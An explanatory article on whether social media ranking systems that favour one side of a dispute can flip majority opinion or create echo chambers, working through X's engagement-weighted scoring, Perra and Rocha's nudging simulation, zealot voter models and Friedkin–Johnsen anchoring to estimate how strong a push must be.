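# Algorithmic nudging in social media feeds: can a ranking system that favours one opinion flip the majority and create echo chambers?

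## What it means for a feed to push an opinion

A social media feed is the list of posts that a platform such as Facebook, TikTok or X (Twitter until July 2023) shows users when they open its site or app. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts the user follows, newest first. In an algorithmic feed, software called a recommender selects and orders the posts, often including some from accounts the user doesn't follow. X uses the algorithmic feed by default. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports that 76% of the active American users surveyed in 2023 had it switched on.

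Whoever controls a feed's ranking system decides much of what the feed's users read about politics, and could favour one side of a disputed question. Researchers disagree about how much this would change opinions. It might turn a minority opinion into the majority one, or it might shift a few people slightly and then have no further effect. Separately, it might create echo chambers, where users hear only from people who share their views.

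### How a platform builds a feed

Feeds contain far more posts than anyone will read, so the order of posts affects what people see even where the platform removes nothing. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*.

X has published much of its code, which makes it the easiest platform to follow step by step. In the May 2026 release, as X (2026) describes it, the system first gathers candidate posts from two places: the accounts a user follows, and the rest of the platform, which it searches for posts that match her past activity. (In the 2023 version this stage produced roughly 1,500 candidates.) Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts she has already seen and posts from accounts she has blocked. A neural network estimates, for each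 post that remains, the probability that she will like it, reply to it, repost it, linger on it, mute its author and so on. The system combines these estimates into a single score,

$$S = \sum_k w_k p_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the predicted probability of action $k$ and $w_k$ is the weight the platform attaches to that action. Blocking, muting and reporting carry negative weights. After some adjustments, such as marking down repeated posts by one author, the system sorts the posts by score and keeps the top ones.

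Other large platforms work in much the same way. Facebook has used a weighted mix of likes, reactions, reshares and comments, while YouTube has ranked videos by how long it expects someone to watch. These actions are all called engagement. Predictions of what any one person will engage with are poor. On most platforms, users engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them, and on TikTok with a little over 5%. The predictions are much better in aggregate, which is what matters for public opinion.

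The probabilities are forecasts that can be right or wrong, but Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, call the weights "a judgment made by the platform". That judgment can determine which of two posts ranks higher. In X's 2023 code, a reply counted 13.5, a retweet 1.0 and a like 0.5. Suppose a thoughtful post has a 10% chance of a like, 2% of a retweet and 1% of a reply, while a slogan has a 20% chance of a like, 5% of a retweet and 0.1% of a reply. Counting only these three actions, the thoughtful post scores 0.205 and the slogan about 0.164. In August 2026, X published new weights, with the reply down to 5.0. If the other two weights had stayed the same, the thoughtful post would score 0.12 and the slogan 0.155, so their order would reverse even though neither post had changed and nobody had expressed a view about its subject.

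### Four ways to favour one side

In a hypothetical town about to vote on closing its high street to cars, a resident named Ana reads only the first twenty posts in her feed each evening. Tonight, four support closure, six oppose it, and ten are about football and recipes. The platform wants closure to win, and it has four ways to help.

- **Inserting posts.** The platform places two posts for closure, from people Ana does not follow, near the top of her feed. Two football posts slide below the point where she stops reading. She now sees six posts for closure and six against.
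- **Raising posts.** It multiplies the score of every post for closure by 1.25. Two posts that sat just out of sight climb into view and displace one opposing post and one recipe, which leaves six for and five against. Here every post could come from an account she chose to follow.
- **Lowering the other side's posts.** It multiplies the score of every post against closure by 0.8. Three of them drop out of sight and football takes their places, so she sees four for and three against.
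- **Suggesting accounts to follow.** It recommends two campaigners for closure, and Ana follows one. Tonight's posts stay as they were, but from tomorrow the campaigner's posts reach her as posts she asked for.

Multiplying one side's scores by 1.25 puts the posts about the high street in the same order as multiplying the other side's by 0.8. But raising one side makes the dispute more prominent in Ana's feed compared with other topics, while lowering the other side makes it less prominent. This difference might matter if the platform wanted the closure to pass without much argument.

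Lowering a post can also reduce its reach disproportionately, because when fewer people see it, fewer pass it on. In a simulation by the Knight First Amendment Institute, a 10% cut in the chance that a user sees a post barely changed the post's reach, whereas a 20% cut reduced it tenfold. The exact figures depend on the simulated network. On a real platform, users would struggle to notice either cut to their own posts, because reach varies so widely anyway.

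Suggesting accounts works more slowly, but its effect may last longest. Gauthier and colleagues moved some X users from the chronological to the algorithmic feed for about seven weeks. Those users began to follow more conservative activists, so even their chronological feeds would have contained more conservative posts. The experiment could not distinguish follows prompted by X's suggestions from those prompted by seeing the activists' posts. If Ana follows the campaigner and then goes back to a chronological feed, she will still see the campaigner's posts.

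### How this differs from an ordinary nudge

Such a push can be called a stance nudge, which means adding, raising or lowering posts in a feed to favour one side of a disputed question. The word "nudge" comes from the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Their definition, which Hansen (2016) examines closely in *The Definition of Nudge and Libertarian Paternalism*, covers any feature of the "choice architecture", meaning the setting in which people choose, that predictably changes what they do without taking away any of their options or giving them a strong financial reason to choose differently. Thaler and Sunstein add that a nudge must take little effort or expense to avoid. For example, putting fruit at eye level in a cafeteria is a nudge, but banning junk food is not.

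A stance nudge clearly meets the first part of this definition, because it forbids nothing and Ana remains free to search for any argument against closure. But it is harder to avoid than the nudge in the cafeteria. A diner who prefers cake can see both the cake and the fruit, and can reach past the fruit. Ana cannot tell which of her twenty posts are there because of the push, and she cannot see the posts they replaced. She could switch to a chronological feed, if the platform offers one, but she would first need a reason to suspect that her feed was being skewed.

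The purpose may differ too. Thaler and Sunstein developed the nudge as a tool of what they call libertarian paternalism, which steers people towards choices that leave them "better off, as judged by themselves". Their definition of a nudge does not include this condition, and Hansen points out that supermarkets arrange their shelves to influence customers without being paternalists. So a platform that tilts the high-street debate to please an advertiser or its owner could still be nudging by their definition, but without the justification Thaler and Sunstein had in mind.

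In *‘Hypernudge’*, the legal scholar Karen Yeung (2016) describes data-driven nudges that adjust to each person, update as that person reacts, and can reach millions of people at once. A speed hump, by contrast, slows one or two cars at a time and treats an ambulance like any other vehicle.

Hansen's revised definition, however, restricts nudges to influences that work through people's biases, habits and mental limits, and excludes factual information and rational argument. A feed exploits habit, since people stop reading after a while. But the posts may contain good arguments, and Ana may change her mind because one of them convinces her. A stance nudge is probably best understood as part nudge and part one-sided supply of information.

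### Deliberate pushes and by-products

In the high-street example, someone at the platform chose which opinion to favour. A feed can also come to favour one political side without anyone intending it, because some kinds of political post attract more engagement than others.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, measured this on Twitter in February 2023. For 806 users, they collected the first ten tweets that the engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts those users followed, then asked the users to rate them all. The political tweets chosen by the engagement-based ranking were more partisan than those among the most recent tweets, and more hostile to the other side, both by 0.24 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary, used as a unit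 of effect size). Milli and colleagues counted partisanship as distance from the centre in either direction, so this result doesn't show which side gained. *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026), a study of YouTube's news recommender during the 2022 French presidential campaign, likewise found extra visibility for both the far left and the far right, at the expense of the centre.

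A push that is only a by-product of ranking favours one side if that side is better at provoking reactions. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, argues that populist and right-wing accounts on X draw a disproportionate share of likes, replies and reposts, and that a model trained on those reactions learns to promote them. According to the same article, earlier versions of X's code contained explicit preferences, including one for the posts of X's owner, Elon Musk. X now says its system has no hand-written rules about which content is relevant.

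If opponents of the high-street closure began to write the angrier, more shareable posts, a by-product tilt would shift in their favour within days, whereas a deliberate push would still favour the closure's supporters. In practice the two can be hard to tell apart, because a platform may discover that its ranking happens to help the side it prefers and decide to leave the ranking alone. The cause makes no difference to Ana as she reads her twenty posts, but it matters for assigning blame and for predicting whether the tilt will last.

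### Flips, echo chambers and two kinds of polarisation

People who worry about feeds often confuse four outcomes. A majority flip happens when an opinion's share of a population rises from less than half to more than half. An echo chamber is a group whose members see almost only opinions they already share. Issue polarisation means that opinions on an issue move further apart. Affective polarisation means that supporters of rival parties come to dislike each other more. Researchers commonly measure it by asking people how warmly they feel towards each party.

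Any of these can occur without the others. For example, ten residents of Ana's town might hold views scored from 0 (firmly against closure) to 10 (firmly for it). At the start, four of them are at 6 and six are at 4. Everyone reads posts from both sides and rates the party they oppose at 50 out of 100.

| What changes | For / against | Scores of the two camps | Posts people see | Rating of rival party |
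|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 4 / 6 | 6 and 4 | Both sides | 50 |
| Majority flip only | 6 / 4 | 6 and 4 | Both sides | 50 |
| Echo chamber only | 4 / 6 | 6 and 4 | Own side only | 50 |
| Issue polarisation only | 4 / 6 | 9 and 1 | Both sides | 50 |
| Affective polarisation only | 4 / 6 | 6 and 4 | Both sides | 20 |

The flip requires only two lukewarm opponents to become lukewarm supporters, and it leaves the overall spread of opinion exactly as wide as before. Gauthier and colleagues found a similar pattern in an experiment with real people. Moving them onto X's algorithmic feed shifted their views on policies and current events by 0.12 s.d. in a conservative direction, but did not change their affective polarisation or party loyalty.

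A push towards one side has no obvious effect on echo chambers. A feed that favours closure shows opponents more arguments they disagree with and supporters more of what they already believe.

### What a model of opinions can show

Platforms are unlikely to let outsiders try to flip a country's majority, so much of the debate relies on simulations. An opinion-dynamics model is a set of rules for how simulated people change their opinions after seeing those of others. *Opinion dynamics*, a recent review by Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026), denotes person $i$'s opinion at time $t$ by $x_i(t)$. The opinion may be a yes or no, or a number on a scale such as −1 to 1. The modeller gives everyone a starting opinion, decides who sees whose opinions, and applies an updating rule repeatedly.

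The simplest well-known rule is the voter model, in which each person adopts an opinion with a probability equal to its share of the opinions they see. If Ana sees four posts for closure and six against, she will favour closure with probability 0.4. When the platform inserts its two posts, the count becomes six to six and the probability rises to 0.5. She then posts her own view, her friends see it, and the process continues through the town.

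Such a model is useful for working out consequences that are hard to predict by intuition, such as whether these small shifts add up or cancel out when thousands of people copy each other. It also lets a researcher change one assumption while holding the rest fixed, which is nearly impossible on a live platform.

A model cannot establish that people follow its rule. The basic voter model leaves out memory and conviction, which is partly why everyone in it is easy to sway. A simulation step also has no fixed length, so a flip after 200 steps could mean a month or a decade unless someone ties the steps to observations. Starnini and colleagues report that large datasets have made it much more feasible to check models against observations, but they acknowledge that the data can be an indirect or biased guide to what people think.

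### The rival answers

One view is that a small push wins if it lasts long enough. *Modelling Opinion Dynamics in the Age of Algorithmic Personalisation* (Perra and Rocha, 2018) reports this result from a simulation in which the platform replaces a share $z$ (the nudge strength) of the posts in every feed with posts expressing the opinion it favours. The opposing view is that people's resistance limits or defeats the push. They may keep drifting back to the opinion they started with (an anchor), ignore opinions too far from their own (bounded confidence), or live among others who never change their minds and keep arguing (zealots).

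People would still disagree about whether such a push is wrong even if they agreed on the size of its effect. Some critics regard a hidden push as manipulation because it bypasses a person's own reasoning. Others start from the fact, stressed in *Democracy Needs Reach* (2026), that policy managers and software engineers at every platform decide daily what users see. If such choices are unavoidable, favouring an opinion may be one more ranking decision, to be judged on its merits.

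## The case that a small, constant push wins

Perra and Rocha make this case most directly. They concluded from a simulation, published in *Scientific Reports* in 2019, that "even minimal nudging is able to change the status quo". That is true within their model, and a short calculation shows why. It also helps separate changes that would only slow the push from changes that would defeat it.

### How the simulation works

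The simulation has 100,000 users. Each holds one of two opinions, A or B, and has a fixed set of friends. At each time step, a user has some probability of becoming active. An active user first posts her current opinion to all her friends. She then reads her feed, which holds up to twenty posts, and chooses an opinion by the voter model's rule. If six of twenty posts favour A, she has a 30% chance of choosing A, whatever her previous opinion.

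In the original voter model, which has no feed, a randomly chosen person copies one randomly chosen neighbour. This is equivalent to copying one random post. Mobilia (2012), in *Commitment versus persuasion in the three-party constrained voter model*, describes such voters as having "no self confidence".

Some users are far more active than others. A user's probability of being active in a given step ranges from 0.01 to 1 and averages 0.1, but the distribution is so skewed that about half the users post less than once in thirty steps.

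Between a user's visits, her friends' posts pile up in a hidden list, which also keeps the posts she saw last time. When she returns, the platform picks up to twenty posts from the list and deletes the rest. Perra and Rocha tried four ways of picking posts: at random, oldest first, newest first, or those that match the user's current opinion first (preference sorting).

They ran each method on five friendship networks. In a tightly knit network, a person's friends tend to be friends with each other. Some of the networks also have short chains, so a few introductions connect any two strangers, and one has hubs, users with very many friends.

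### What sorting does without a push

When A and B started with equal shares, they stayed equal for all 500 steps, under every sorting method and on every network. When A started at 20%, it stayed at 20% under random, oldest-first and newest-first sorting. None of these methods depends on what a post says, so on average a feed contains the same mix of opinions as the population.

Preference sorting, however, shrank the 20% minority to between 6% and 9%, mostly within the first 200 steps. A user who holds B and has twenty B posts waiting sees only those, so she cannot switch. A user who holds A rarely has twenty A posts waiting, so B posts fill the rest of her feed and she may well switch. The minority therefore loses people faster than it gains them, but it did not die out, even in runs where it started at 1%.

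| Network | Friends per user | Tightly knit | Short chains | A's share after 500 steps of preference sorting, from 20% | Like-minded clusters, from an even start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, with hubs | 5.5 on average | No | Yes | 8% | None |
| Random, without hubs | 6 on average | No | Yes | 6% | Slight, under preference sorting only |
| Ring | 6 | Yes | No | 9% | Strong |
| Ring with 1% of links rewired | 6 on average | Yes | Yes | 9% | Strong |
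| Grid | 4 | No | No | 9% | Moderate |

The last column shows the simulation's evidence on echo chambers. Perra and Rocha measured the share of each user's friends who held opinion A, and compared the pattern at step 500 with the random distribution at the start. They treated a rise in one-sided neighbourhoods as a sign of echo chambers. On the tightly knit networks, these neighbourhoods became more common even while the overall population stayed split 50–50.

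Much of this clustering had little to do with ranking. It appeared on the tightly knit networks under all four methods, including random selection, because friends who share friends keep copying one another until whole groups agree. Preference sorting usually increased the clustering. But with only five posts in the feed, random and newest-first sorting produced more clustering than preference sorting did, according to the supplement to Perra and Rocha's 2018 preprint.

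When A started at 20%, the number of neighbourhoods made up of A supporters grew about a hundredfold on the tightly knit networks. But if opinions are scattered at random and everyone has six friends, the chance that all six hold A is 0.2⁶, or about 6.4 users in 100,000. A hundredfold increase brings that to roughly 640 in 100,000, still under 1% of the population. These pockets helped A survive, and its share fell less on the tightly knit networks than on the random ones.

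### What happens when the platform pushes

Perra and Rocha then had the platform push opinion A. In the main runs the nudge strength $z$ was 0.1, so the platform replaced two posts in every twenty with posts for A. Opinion moved towards A on every network and under every sorting method. A started at 20%, took the lead after about 100 to 150 steps, and by step 500 almost everyone held it.

Random selection led to unanimity fastest on all five networks. The paper suggests this is because it favours neither a user's current opinion nor her friends' past ones. Oldest-first sorting was the slowest, since it keeps showing people their friends' old opinions.

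With one post in twenty replaced, A still won, but the details of the feed mattered more. A now won more slowly under preference sorting than under random or newest-first selection, especially on the tightly knit networks and the grid, where clusters of B supporters slowed its spread. If every friend's post in a user's feed favours B, the one inserted post gives her only a 5% chance of switching on each visit, and if she switches, her friends still hold B. Once three posts in twenty were replaced, replacing more or beginning with a larger starting share saved little further time, except under oldest-first sorting.

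Existing opinion clusters delayed the push, but it then dissolved the ones that held B. This is the opposite of the effect that critics of personalised feeds usually fear. By step 500, most users had friends who nearly all agreed with A. The entire network had in effect become one echo chamber, but the population was not polarised because no rival chamber remained.

### Why the push wins

Perra and Rocha used simulations and left a mathematical treatment to later work. The calculation below, which is not from their paper, simplifies their model by assuming that everyone is equally active and that each feed is filled with fresh posts that reflect current opinion.

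Let $a$ be the share of the population holding A, and $p$ the probability that a user is active in a given step. A share $1-z$ of her feed comes from friends, of whom a share $a$ support A on average. The remaining share $z$ comes from the platform and always supports A. She therefore leaves with opinion A with probability $(1-z)a + z$. Before her visit, the probability that she held A was $a$. The difference between the two, multiplied by the share of users who are active, is the change per step:

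$$\frac{da}{dt} = p\,[(1-z)a + z - a] = pz(1-a).$$

The right-hand side is positive whenever $z$ is above zero and anyone still holds B, so even a very small push wins if it lasts. Friends' posts have no net effect on the total, because copying converts as many people from A to B as from B to A. Only the inserted posts move the average, always towards A.

Solving the equation gives

$$1 - a(t) = (1-a_0)\,e^{-pzt},$$

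where $a_0$ is the starting share. Opinion A reaches half the population at

$$t^* = \frac{1}{pz}\ln\frac{1-a_0}{0.5}.$$

With $a_0 = 0.2$, $p = 0.1$ and $z = 0.1$, the flip comes at about step 47. Halving the push doubles the wait.

| Share of the feed replaced | Steps until A reaches 50%, from 20% | Steps until A reaches 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 470 | 2,773 |
| 5% (one post in twenty) | 94 | 555 |
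| 10% (two in twenty) | 47 | 277 |
| 15% (three in twenty) | 31 | 185 |

The starting share makes little difference. An opinion that begins at 1% needs 68 steps to reach half the population, only 21 more than one that begins at 20%. Population size does not appear in the formula, so a country would flip as quickly as a village. It also does not matter who is friends with whom, as long as everyone has the same number of friends and feeds do not sort by opinion. This fits the narrow range of flip times that Perra and Rocha found across very different networks.

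The published paper gives the push as 1% when it describes friends' opinions at step 500, by which time B was "almost extinguished". According to the formula, a 1% push would have brought A only to about 52% by then, so the 1% is probably a mistake for 10%.

### Why the simulation is slower than the formula

The formula predicts a flip at step 47, but the simulation took 100 to 150 steps. Part of the gap may come from the charts, which show only every fiftieth step. Uneven activity explains some of the rest. The most active users see the inserted posts early and switch to A early. After that, many of the inserted posts go to people who already agree, while the majority, who are rarely active, have hardly looked at their feeds. Including the simulation's spread of activity in the formula delays the predicted flip to about step 55.

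Old posts probably add a longer delay. An average user has about six friends, who each post about once in ten steps, so she receives about six new posts between visits. The rest of her twenty-post feed is left over from earlier visits, when fewer people held A. But posts that the platform inserted earlier could also linger, which would strengthen the push. Perra and Rocha did not measure these effects separately, so the delay is only partly explained.

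Converting steps into weeks or years is a bigger problem. The average user is active once in ten steps, so 100 to 150 steps amount to ten to fifteen visits. The majority would flip in about two weeks if people reconsidered the question every evening, but the flip would take more than a decade if they reconsidered it once a year. The rule that people reconsider at every visit looks doubtful for politics, because the X users in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment shifted only slightly in seven weeks. However, the strength of the nudge in that experiment was not known.

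### A platform as a zealot

Physicists worked out much of this before anyone applied it to feeds. In their models, the platform's inserted posts would count as a zealot, meaning an agent that others can copy but that never changes its own opinion.

Without zealots, the voter model does not favour any opinion. The average share of each opinion stays constant, as Starnini and colleagues explain, and a finite population eventually reaches unanimity by chance alone. If everyone has the same number of friends, an opinion that starts at 20% has a 20% chance of becoming unanimous. On networks where anyone can copy anyone, the time to reach unanimity grows in proportion to the number of people.

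Kitching, Ramirez and colleagues (2025) note in *Breaking co-existence* that a single zealot guarantees that a finite population will eventually agree with it. The same happens in an infinite population if zealots for one side make up any fixed fraction, however small.

The bias can be strong even when the zealot has little influence over any one person. In *Polarization and Consensus by Opposing External Sources*, Bhat and Redner (2019) added a news source with a fixed opinion to a population in which everyone can influence everyone else. Suppose there are 128 people, and each gives the source no more attention than they give any one acquaintance. If 20% of them start out sharing the source's opinion, the paper's formula gives that opinion a 71% chance of reaching unanimity before its rival, up from 20% without the source. If the rival reaches unanimity first, the source keeps drawing people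 away from it.

How fast a zealot wins depends heavily on its reach. Mobilia reports that on an infinite grid, where people hear only from their immediate neighbours, a single person with a lasting bias towards one opinion eventually wins everyone over. But opposition fades in proportion to $1/\ln t$, so halving it again means squaring the time elapsed. A platform is faster because it reaches everyone at once. With a push of two posts in twenty, opposition halves every 69 steps, according to the formula above.

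### When someone pushes back

The claim that any push wins depends on having no opposition that is equally fixed. Suppose that a second source fills a share $z_B$ of every feed with posts for B, while the first fills a share $z_A$ with posts for A. The same reasoning gives

$$\frac{da}{dt} = p\,[z_A(1-a) - z_B a].$$

Opinion stops moving when the two terms cancel, at

$$a^* = \frac{z_A}{z_A + z_B}.$$

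If A's backers control 10% of the feed and B's backers control 15%, support for A settles at 40%, whether it began at 5% or 95%. With $p = 0.1$, it covers half the remaining distance every 28 steps. Only the ratio between the pushes affects the final balance, so pushes of 1% and 1.5% would also produce 40%, but ten times more slowly. A can win a majority only if its backers control more of the feed than B's.

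Bhat and Redner derived an equation of the same form for two opposed news sources. Mobilia, Petersen and Redner (2007), in *On the Role of Zealotry in the Voter Model*, derived one for zealots, people who never change their minds. In one of their simulations of 1,000 voters, with 120 zealots for one opinion and 60 for the other, support for the first opinion hovered around two-thirds, as the ratio of zealots predicts.

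Mobilia and colleagues also found that a few zealots on each side can keep a very large population close to an even split. When both sides have the same number of zealots, the typical swing in opinion depends on that number and hardly at all on the number of other people. By their formula, 32 zealots on each side would usually keep a population of a million within about six percentage points of an even split, provided that anyone could copy anyone. They offered this as one reason repeated elections in democracies never end in unanimity.

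Most political disputes have committed people on at least one side. Imagine that 10% of users are committed opponents of A, who post as often as everyone else, and that A has no committed supporters apart from the platform. If the platform replaced two posts in twenty, support for A among all users would settle at 47%, just short of a majority. If it replaced three in twenty, support would settle at 57%. A push therefore does need a minimum strength to win a majority. In general, it must exceed the ratio of committed opponents to everyone else, which here is 10 to 90, or about 11% of the feed.

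Support also stays below 100% if users occasionally change their minds for unrelated reasons. Khalil, San Miguel and Toral (2018), in *Zealots in the mean-field noisy voter model*, show that random switching has the same effect as adding pairs of opposed zealots. If users ignored their feeds on one visit in twenty and chose an opinion by coin toss, the 10% push would still end at 83% support.

### Copying in proportion

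The calculation so far assumes that influence grows exactly in line with numbers, so that doubling the posts for A doubles the chance of choosing A. Kitching and colleagues examined what happens to zealots' power when this fails. In one of their models, people switch to an opinion at a rate proportional to its share among those they see, raised to a power $q$. Applied to a feed, with $f = (1-z)a + z$ as the share of posts for A, the rule becomes

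$$\frac{da}{dt} = p\,[(1-a)f^q - a(1-f)^q].$$

Setting $q = 1$ recovers the voter model. Small groups have disproportionate influence when $q$ is below 1, and large groups do when $q$ is above 1. The table gives the long-run result for an opinion that starts at 20%.

| How influence grows with numbers | No push | Two posts in twenty replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Less than in proportion ($q = 0.5$) | Rises to 50% | Rises to 55% |
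| In proportion ($q = 1$) | Stays at 20% | Rises to 100% |
| More than in proportion ($q = 2$) | Falls to 0% | Falls to 2% |

A small, lasting push always wins over almost everybody only under exact proportionality. With $q = 2$, the push that had done so fails to stop the minority from shrinking. The platform would need to control more than a sixth of the feed, or at least four posts in twenty, before an opinion starting at 20% could grow into a majority. With $q = 0.5$, the push produces a majority, but the opinion would have reached half the population without help, and no push, however strong, can produce unanimity.

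The evidence about which rule people follow is mixed. Kitching and colleagues cite experiments with human participants in which influence grew less than in proportion to group size. But Starnini and colleagues point out that persuading someone, unlike informing them, often takes several people, which favours the majority. Also, if $q$ were below 1 and nothing else mattered, minority opinions would drift up to 50% support unaided, and it is hard to believe that they generally do.

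### The other assumptions

Several of the model's other assumptions affect how fast the majority flips more than whether it flips. One is that users trust an inserted post as much as a friend's. If they gave it half the weight, the flip would come at about step 89 instead of step 47. Only complete distrust would prevent it.

The model also treats every post in the feed as a post about the disputed question. In a real feed, we should measure the push against posts on that question alone. In the high-street example, the two posts the platform added were 10% of the twenty posts in Ana's feed but 17% of the twelve about the high street. On a subject her friends mentioned only twice, the same two posts would be half of what she saw. Opinion on an obscure question is therefore easier to push than opinion on a prominent one, at least until opponents notice and start posting.

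Perra and Rocha list other limits, including that friends whose opinions diverge may stop following each other. This would probably tilt feeds further towards what users already believe. Preference sorting gives some idea of the effect because it hides opposing friends' posts, and it slowed the push without stopping it. Even if users could unfollow friends, the model gives them no way to avoid the platform's push.

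According to the paper, close friends and relatives may also influence people more than other contacts do, but the model counts all friends equally. Real ranking systems draw on a user's history and on what is popular, which none of the four sorting methods does in full. Real networks also contain distinct communities and change over time. It is hard to guess whether these features would help or hinder a push overall.

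Perra and Rocha's most important caveat is that some people need repeated exposure to an opinion before they switch, which could delay a flip or make one less likely. In their simulation, someone who has held B for 400 steps is as easy to convert as someone who adopted it on her last visit. If people instead kept drifting back towards an anchor opinion, part of each visit's effect would wear off before the next, and support for A could level off below half however long the push continued.

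## The case that people resist the push

In the plain copying model, a user keeps no memory of her earlier opinion after reading her feed. Other models let her resist. Some forms of resistance can stop a majority flip, while others only delay it or keep it from becoming unanimous.

### Returning to a starting opinion

The standard model of an anchor is the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. Opinions are numbers, here from −1 to +1. At each step, person $i$ mixes her starting opinion with the opinions she sees:

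$$x_i(t+1) = (1-s_i)\,x_i(0) + s_i\sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j(t).$$

The weight $w_{ij}$ is the share of her attention that she gives to person $j$, and $s_i$ is her openness to influence. In *Boundary-Value Friedkin-Johnsen Dynamics and Influence-Based Centralities on Networks* (2026), someone with $s_i = 0$ never moves, and someone with $s_i = 1$ adopts the average of what she sees. If everyone keeps some attachment to a starting opinion, and chains of influence connect everyone, opinions eventually stop changing. Each person ends at a fixed weighted average of everybody's starting opinions, according to a result in *Intransigence or compromise* (2026). Disagreement can therefore last for ever, unlike in a population where everyone has $s_i = 1$ and reaches consensus.

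This model treats a platform as one more source, with its opinion fixed at +1. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) uses an equation of this kind, in which a user who clicks on a recommendation mixes her starting opinion, her friends' opinions and the recommended one.

The following example is not from any of these papers. Suppose that everyone is equally open and equally influential, and that the average opinion starts at −0.6, as it would if 20% of people were at +1 and 80% at −1. The platform replaces a share $z$ of what everyone sees with posts at +1. The average opinion $m$ then changes according to

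$$m(t+1) = (1-s)(-0.6) + s\,[(1-z)\,m(t) + z],$$

and it stops moving at

$$m^* = \frac{(1-s)(-0.6) + sz}{1 - s(1-z)}.$$

| Weight on what people see ($s$) | Final average with two posts in twenty replaced | Share of the feed the platform must exceed to bring the average above zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.53 | Impossible |
| 0.5 | −0.45 | 60% |
| 0.7 | −0.30 | 26% |
| 0.8 | −0.14 | 15% |
| 0.9 | +0.16 | 7% |
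| 1 (no anchor) | +1 | Any share |

The last column comes from setting $m^*$ above zero, which requires

$$z > \frac{0.6\,(1-s)}{s}.$$

The push now has a threshold that depends heavily on openness. At $s = 0.9$, two posts in twenty are enough, but at $s = 0.5$ the platform would have to fill more than twelve of the twenty. If $s$ is below 0.375, the average stays negative even when the platform controls the entire feed.

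Mollabagher and Naghizadeh assume that people give their starting opinion at least as much weight as their friends' opinions. If so, the platform in this example would need more than 37.5% of the feed, or at least eight posts in twenty. They justify the assumption with the psychological idea that people return to a baseline after a temporary change. But they did not measure the weights, which means that much of the resistance in the model comes from this assumption rather than from data.

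The starting position matters much more than under plain copying. If the average began at −0.1 instead of −0.6, the threshold at $s = 0.5$ would fall from 60% of the feed to 10%. Anchors therefore offer far less protection when people are already almost evenly divided.

The timing also differs from plain copying, under which opinion keeps moving for as long as the push lasts and stays where it is when the push ends. Here, at $s = 0.5$ and $z = 0.1$, the first three updates produce 91% of the push's total effect, and continuing it for years would add only the remaining 9%. Once the push stops, the average returns to −0.6, covering half the remaining distance at each update.

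A push can also have a much larger effect on a user when it reaches her friends too. If the platform pushed a single user while her friends' average stayed at −0.6, she would move from −0.6 to −0.52 at $s = 0.5$, and to −0.46 at $s = 0.9$. If it pushed everyone, the average would move to −0.45 and +0.16 respectively, because each person would also see friends whose opinions had shifted. An experiment that changed the feeds of a few scattered users would miss this added effect, which is largest when people are very open to influence.

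### When the average moves but the majority doesn't

An average opinion above zero does not necessarily mean that most people favour A. Suppose that the 80 opponents in every hundred people start at −1 and the 20 supporters at +1, that $s = 0.5$, and that the platform fills 16 of every 20 posts. The average settles at +0.11, but the opponents settle at −0.09 and the supporters at +0.91, so four people in five still lean against A. At this value of $s$, the platform would have to fill the whole feed just to bring the opponents to zero.

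The opposite error is also possible. If 55 people started at −0.27 and 45 at −1, the average would again be about −0.6. Replacing half the feed would move the 55 above zero but leave the average slightly negative.

Kitching and colleagues studied a model with yes-or-no opinions that avoids the problem. In this partisan voter model, each person has a permanent preference for one opinion but can hold either. When she meets someone who disagrees with her, she switches with probability $(1+\varepsilon)/2$ if that moves her towards her preferred opinion and $(1-\varepsilon)/2$ if it moves her away. Zealots for one side can still win over everyone, but only if they make up more than $2\varepsilon^2/(1+\varepsilon^2)$ of the population. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, where people are three times as likely to switch towards their preference as away from it, the threshold is 40%.

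In their version, half the population prefers each opinion. Changing that split, and treating the platform's posts as the zealots, gives the push that A needs for a majority:

| How much more readily people switch towards their preference | Push needed if 20% prefer A | Push needed if 45% prefer A |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 12% | 2% |
| 2 times | 21% | 4% |
| 3 times | 35% | 7% |

This confirms the main lesson of the Friedkin–Johnsen example without relying on an average. Fairly mild preferences are enough to overcome a push of two posts in twenty when most people prefer the other side, but even strong preferences are not enough when the two sides are close.

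### How long an anchor lasts

Being slow to change your mind is different from having an anchor. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, describe a user who mixes her *present* opinion with what the platform recommends:

$$x(t+1) = (1-\alpha)\,x(t) + \alpha r.$$

If the recommendation $r$ stays at the same value, she always ends up agreeing with it, however small $\alpha$ is. With $\alpha = 0.01$, her distance from the recommendation halves every 69 updates. Stubbornness of this kind only slows the change in her opinion. There is a threshold only when her starting opinion permanently pulls her back.

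The pull of a person's original view is probably not permanent. Someone who has spent five years in favour of closing the high street may no longer feel drawn to the view she held before. *Wisdom of Crowds Effects under Antagonistic Interactions and Correlated Opinions* (2025) includes a version of the Friedkin–Johnsen model that allows for this, in which people go through a series of discussions and start each one with the opinions they held at the end of the last.

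Adding a constant push to that version removes the threshold altogether. If each discussion lasts long enough for opinions to settle, the distance between the average opinion and +1 shrinks each time by the factor

$$\frac{1-s}{1-s(1-z)},$$

which is below 1 for any push above zero. At $s = 0.5$ and $z = 0.1$, the average goes from −0.6 to −0.45, −0.32, −0.20, −0.09 and then +0.01. The push that could never bring the average above zero with a fixed anchor does so in five rounds with a movable one. If a round lasted a month, the anchor would be a minor obstacle. If it lasted a generation, the anchor would in effect be fixed for any one political campaign.

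People might also defend their starting opinions deliberately. In Mollabagher and Naghizadeh's model, a "reactive" user lowers her chance of clicking on recommendations each time she finds her opinion has moved too far from her starting opinion. If the recommendations and her friends' opinions both stay far enough from that starting opinion, she eventually stops clicking, and the platform loses its direct influence over her.

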